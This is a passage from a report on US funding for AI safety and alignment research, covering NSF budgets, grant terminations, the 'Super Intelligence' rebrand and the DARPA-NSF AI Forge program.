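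If NSF issued a call for research on "the safety of Super Intelligence", the official definition means the call could cover collision avoidance for drones, the control of systems smarter than any human, or both. Applicants would have to guess, or ask a program officer. Searching for the term later would not show how much NSF had spent on controlling smarter-than-human systems, because every new AI grant might contain it. A reader of NSF's page might also conclude that the agency spends $700 million a year on superintelligence in the usual sense.

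The same ambiguity affects legislation. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence on September 23, the day after Trump's speech. If "superintelligence" had its official meaning, the headline would describe a ban on all AI. A bill can define its own terms, but most people who hear about it will never read the definition.

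The White House argues that the old name no longer fits the technology. According to the order, as quoted by Giella, today's most advanced systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and therefore represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, told Newsweek that the name reflects where the industry is already heading. The name may suit the most advanced systems, but Trump applied it to everything the statute covers, most of which is far less capable.

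Litt (2026) objected in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters* that the language around AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". "Artificial" reminds people that someone made the system and can answer for what it does. Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models near or past superintelligence, which would mean Congress and federal agencies used the term differently.

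None of these critics has shown that the new name makes the government less interested in safety, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force, which Trump set up after the order, gave developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire outside safety auditors.

The name could matter more to NSF if Congress writes it into law. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, 60 days from the signing to propose a legal definition of SI and any changes to the existing definition of AI. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, listed the statutes that authorize NSF's research among those the proposal could affect, and expected agencies to start using the new term in their solicitations. Until Congress acts, the 2020 Act still requires the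 director to fund trustworthy AI, whatever the agency calls the field on its website.

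## What has happened to university funding for AI safety and alignment research?

Trump has asked Congress to largely spare NSF's AI research while cutting the agency as a whole by more than half. For fiscal 2026, NSF requested $655.23 million for AI, 3.1 percent more than it had planned for fiscal 2024. Two years of inflation would probably cancel that rise. The AI chapter of the request, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives these amounts in millions of dollars:

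| Directorate or office | Fiscal 2024 plan | Fiscal 2026 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and Information Science (CISE) | 342.18 | 284.54 | −16.8% |
| Engineering | 77.80 | 83.19 | +6.9% |
| Mathematical and Physical Sciences | 73.07 | 90.07 | +23.3% |
| Technology, Innovation and Partnerships | 72.23 | 72.23 | 0 |
| STEM Education | 35.00 | 35.00 | 0 |
| Biological Sciences | 20.00 | 50.00 | +150% |
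| Social, Behavioral and Economic Sciences | 12.42 | 15.00 | +20.8% |
| Geosciences, including polar programs | 1.95 | 24.20 | more than twelvefold |
| Integrative Activities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Total | 635.65 | 655.23 | +3.1% |

CISE, which ran the fairness and safety programs, would have lost $57.6 million, and its share of the AI budget would have fallen from 54 to 43 percent. Biology, the geosciences, and the mathematical and physical sciences would have gained a combined $69 million. Those directorates probably fund mostly research that uses AI to study other subjects, such as cells or the climate. If robustness and safety research still received about 6 percent of CISE's AI money, as the Federation of American Scientists estimated for earlier years, it would have lost about $3.5 million a year, roughly a third of what NSF's safety program offered annually.

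NSF did include explainability, robustness and reliable AI software among the topics it planned to support. It did not mention safety, fairness or trustworthiness.

The actual figures for 2026 may differ. Congress gave NSF $8.75 billion for the year, 3.4 percent less than in 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing. In its next budget request, NSF did not estimate how much of that would go to AI.

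For fiscal 2027, Trump requested $3.96 billion for NSF, a cut of 54.7 percent. AI would get $655.2 million, about a sixth of the total but less than NSF had planned for 2025. NSF estimated that it would fund 7 percent of proposals instead of 18 percent. AI researchers would probably do better than average, but they would face new competition from researchers whose fields had lost funding.

In the same budget, Trump proposed raising funding from about $11 million to $27 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's office for evaluating AI models. Part of the increase would pay for new government staff. It might produce useful safety evaluations, but it would not replace university grants.

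### The awards NSF ended

Universities also lost awards they already held. NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) opens with an April 18, 2025, statement in which Sethuraman Panchanathan, then the agency's director, wrote that efforts to broaden participation in science "should not preference some groups at the expense of others". NSF added that it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' protected speech.

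NSF began ending awards that conflicted with these priorities and refused to hear appeals. It reasoned that the researchers had nothing to dispute because it had not accused them of breaking any terms. It also returned pending proposals, some of which outside experts had already reviewed.

The first wave of cancellations ended about 430 awards worth $328 million, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). It came within days of officials from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, arriving at NSF. The union for NSF staff said that the program officers who managed the awards had no visibility into the decisions. By May 21, NSF had ended 1,752 awards worth $1.4 billion, including 839 in STEM education, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* (2025).

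Computer science lost much less. *NSF Summary*, from Grant Witness, a project that tracks terminated grants, lists 85 CISE awards worth $44.6 million, or about 8 percent of the 1,043 awards in its table. NSF's own total is much higher, so CISE may have lost more than 85 awards.

Nobody seems to have counted the terminated awards on fairness or bias in AI. The last awards in the program with Amazon date from 2022, so researchers had probably spent much of that money already. Indicator's *NSF cuts millions in committed support for misinformation research* gives a partial count for misinformation research. Indicator searched NSF's database, found 136 awards that the new policy might affect, and wrote to every lead researcher. Only 28 replied, but their answers, together with public posts, confirmed 25 terminations worth $24.5 million, of which about $7.5 million was unspent.

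Some of these projects were about AI. Shiri Dori-Hacohen lost an award for using AI to detect false or biased health information that disproportionately harms minority groups. At least two others aimed to check whether images and videos were authentic, and IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions researchers who were helping people detect deepfakes. Preventing misuse is part of AI safety, so some safety research did lose its funding.

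The administration's case against misinformation research rests on the belief that the government used university researchers as proxies to restrict what people could post on social media. *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reports that many conservatives hold this view. The researchers respond that it confuses studying how falsehoods spread with the platforms' own decisions to remove posts. Indicator's findings support them, since none of the studies its author reviewed appeared to involve working directly with a platform to remove anything. NSF made 174 awards mentioning misinformation or disinformation under Trump's first administration, nearly as many as the 207 under Biden's.

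### How much depended on a word

NSF told applicants that it had no list of words to avoid, but some researchers had reason to doubt this. In February 2025, NSF reviewed awards containing words related to diversity, equity and inclusion. When it later ended Casey Fiesler's award for teaching people about AI, more than a year early, it gave her no official explanation. Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the abstract was the reason, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025).

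In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a list of 3,483 NSF-funded projects that he accused of promoting diversity, equity and inclusion or "neo-Marxist perspectives about enduring class struggle". They made up more than a tenth of NSF's awards between January 2021 and April 2024, according to NCSA's *In War Against DEI in Science, Researchers See Collateral Damage*. After appearing on the list, Shumpei Maruyama, a cell biologist and Japanese immigrant with permanent residency, was afraid of being deported.

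Education Week (2025) reported that slightly more than half of the awards NSF terminated were on Cruz's list. It also cited a ProPublica analysis that found many of the listed projects had nothing to do with diversity programs. Cruz could fairly reply that NSF had asked applicants to broaden participation in science, so a project on any subject might spend some public money on that aim. But ending the whole project is a crude way to recover that money.

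The descriptions of at least two of NSF's first safety awards also contained such language, but the main press reports on the terminations do not mention any award from the safety program. Harvard's safety award, one of the two closest to alignment, may have been at risk for a different reason. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reports that nearly 200 of the terminated awards belonged to Harvard. NSF ended these as part of a wider action against the university, whatever their subjects.

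Courts have restored only some of the money. On June 23, 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate University of California researchers' awards that it had ended by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions, about one for every fifteen on its May list. In September, a judge in a separate case refused to block the termination of more than 1,600 awards while that case continued (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in National Science Foundation*). The ruling did not settle whether the terminations were lawful.

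NSF has since also stopped payments by suspending awards. Ross (2026) reported in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that in April 2026 the agency suspended 18 awards at the University of California, Berkeley, over claims that researchers had not disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. NSF had terminated two of the awards in 2025, and a court had restored them. Suspensions do not appear in public grant records, and as of late May NSF had not updated its list of terminations for almost a year, so any current total is probably too low.

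### Where safety researchers can apply now

NSF has archived its safety and fairness solicitations. Stone wrote in September 2026 that the agency's funding opportunities were "being consolidated, simplified, and purpose-built". Under this plan, some calls let researchers choose their own questions. In others, NSF sets an objective and lets applicants choose the method, sometimes offering a prize or paying them as they reach agreed milestones.

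On August 17, 2026, NSF released 12 notices of funding opportunity worth more than $1.5 billion. The announcement's headline gives their purpose as "American technological leadership." The opening paragraphs describe foundational research across science and engineering and mention neither AI safety nor trustworthiness. Researchers can still get funding for work on either under a broad notice.

Broad calls for proposals may suit some alignment researchers better if applicants no longer have to define safety as precisely as the old program required. But the old program set money aside for safety, while in a general competition NSF can fund excellent computer science without funding any safety research.

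Political appointees now have more say over awards as well. In August 2025, Trump ordered agencies to have senior appointees review discretionary awards, as the House Science Committee notes. In April 2026, he dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which sets policy for NSF and approves its major awards. A program officer who wants to build a group of safety projects can therefore be less sure that the agency's leaders will approve them.

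### AI Forge

NSF's most direct support for alignment research may now come through a defense program. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House recommended a program to "advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the military, was to lead it in collaboration with NSF and CAISI. In January 2026, eight leading AI companies met with officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies to agree on the main problems.

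DARPA and NSF announced the program on June 1, 2026. Under the plan in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a nonprofit will run a forum of universities, companies and government representatives, which will "fund, guide, and manage" university-led research projects.

The research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, contains 15 challenges, five in each area. In interpretability, DARPA wants methods that identify which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision, because many current methods find only correlations. It warns that automated explanations can be fluent but unfaithful to what the model did. It also asks how people can check scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than human experts. A similar problem makes safety researchers worry about superintelligence in the usual sense.

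DARPA uses "AI control" to mean getting systems to carry out human intentions reliably and keeping people in charge as the systems become more capable, which overlaps heavily with alignment. Adversarial robustness means a system keeps working properly when someone attacks it, for example by planting harmful examples in its training data. NSF's safety program had excluded research on such attacks.

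The agenda is thus a more direct request for alignment research than most of NSF's earlier calls, even though its stated purpose is "American AI dominance". DARPA argues that dominance requires systems "as secure and reliable as they are capable", and that companies neglect some of the necessary research because it brings no immediate profit. Military commanders also have reason to want systems that follow orders, so the dominance framing can support work on alignment, at least where a failure would weaken the country's own forces.

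AI Forge could also give academics access to the most capable models and the computing power to study them, which NSF grants rarely provide. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* reproduces an announcement in which Matthew Marge, the DARPA manager in charge, promised to pair university research with the companies' computing power and models. The people who posted it on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, called the project "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

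AI Forge's funding is modest so far. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information to universities, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more and lasting up to a year. It received nearly 130 responses. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, the company that operates the program's website, gives a lower cap of $1.5 million per project for the first round, not including computing costs. Each university could submit one proposal on one challenge. At that cap, AI Forge would have to fund seven projects a year to match the $10 million that NSF's safety program offered annually.

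In late August 2026, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that runs the forum, was to invite new proposals about every six months. DARPA does not appear to have announced any winners since, and neither agency has said how much of the money will come from NSF.

### Who sets the agenda?

Some academics will object to any work for the military. Others may accept it but worry about what their research makes possible, since an army is more likely to use an autonomous system it can control. A safer system can still cause more harm in total if many more people use it or if governments trust it with weapons. DARPA and NSF say they expect the research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies, and NSF had made a similar argument for its fairness program.

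The defense connection also limits who can take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need government approval to join one. This is a serious restriction because the field has so many foreign students. Secrecy seems to be less of a problem, because the program is for fundamental research and encourages teams to release their results under open-source licenses.

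Companies have more influence over this program than Amazon had over the fairness program. They helped choose the research problems, and their representatives may see what universities submitted about their own capabilities. DARPA tells companies that by joining they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. That infrastructure might be used to judge the companies' own products. A governing council picks the winning projects, but GovSignals does not say who sits on it.

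There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since researchers cannot study the most advanced models without the companies' cooperation, and the companies know a lot about how those models fail. But Benkler's objection to the Amazon program applies more strongly here, because an academic who wanted to show that a company's safety tests were worthless would need the industry's models, and perhaps its goodwill.

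Fairness is not among the 15 challenges, although it matters in national security too. If a face-recognition system at a checkpoint makes more mistakes with one ethnic group, innocent members of that group will be stopped more often. An applicant could present this as a reliability problem, but the agenda doesn't require anyone to look for it.

### Other funders

Researchers who want to study alignment outside a defense program depend on foundations, companies and NSF's general calls for proposals. The total from private funders is hard to estimate because they often announce grants one at a time. NSF says it still wants partnerships with philanthropies, but the safety program that Open Philanthropy helped fund is closed.

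Company support can be very small. Mace AI (2026) announced in October that it was funding one doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability, safety and the evaluation of AI agents. Greg Frank, the company's chief scientist, argued that universities can develop methods that others can inspect and verify independently. The fellowship covers the 2026–27 academic year and can be renewed. AI Forge's projects also last a year at most. NSF's safety awards ran for up to four years, much closer to the length of a doctorate.
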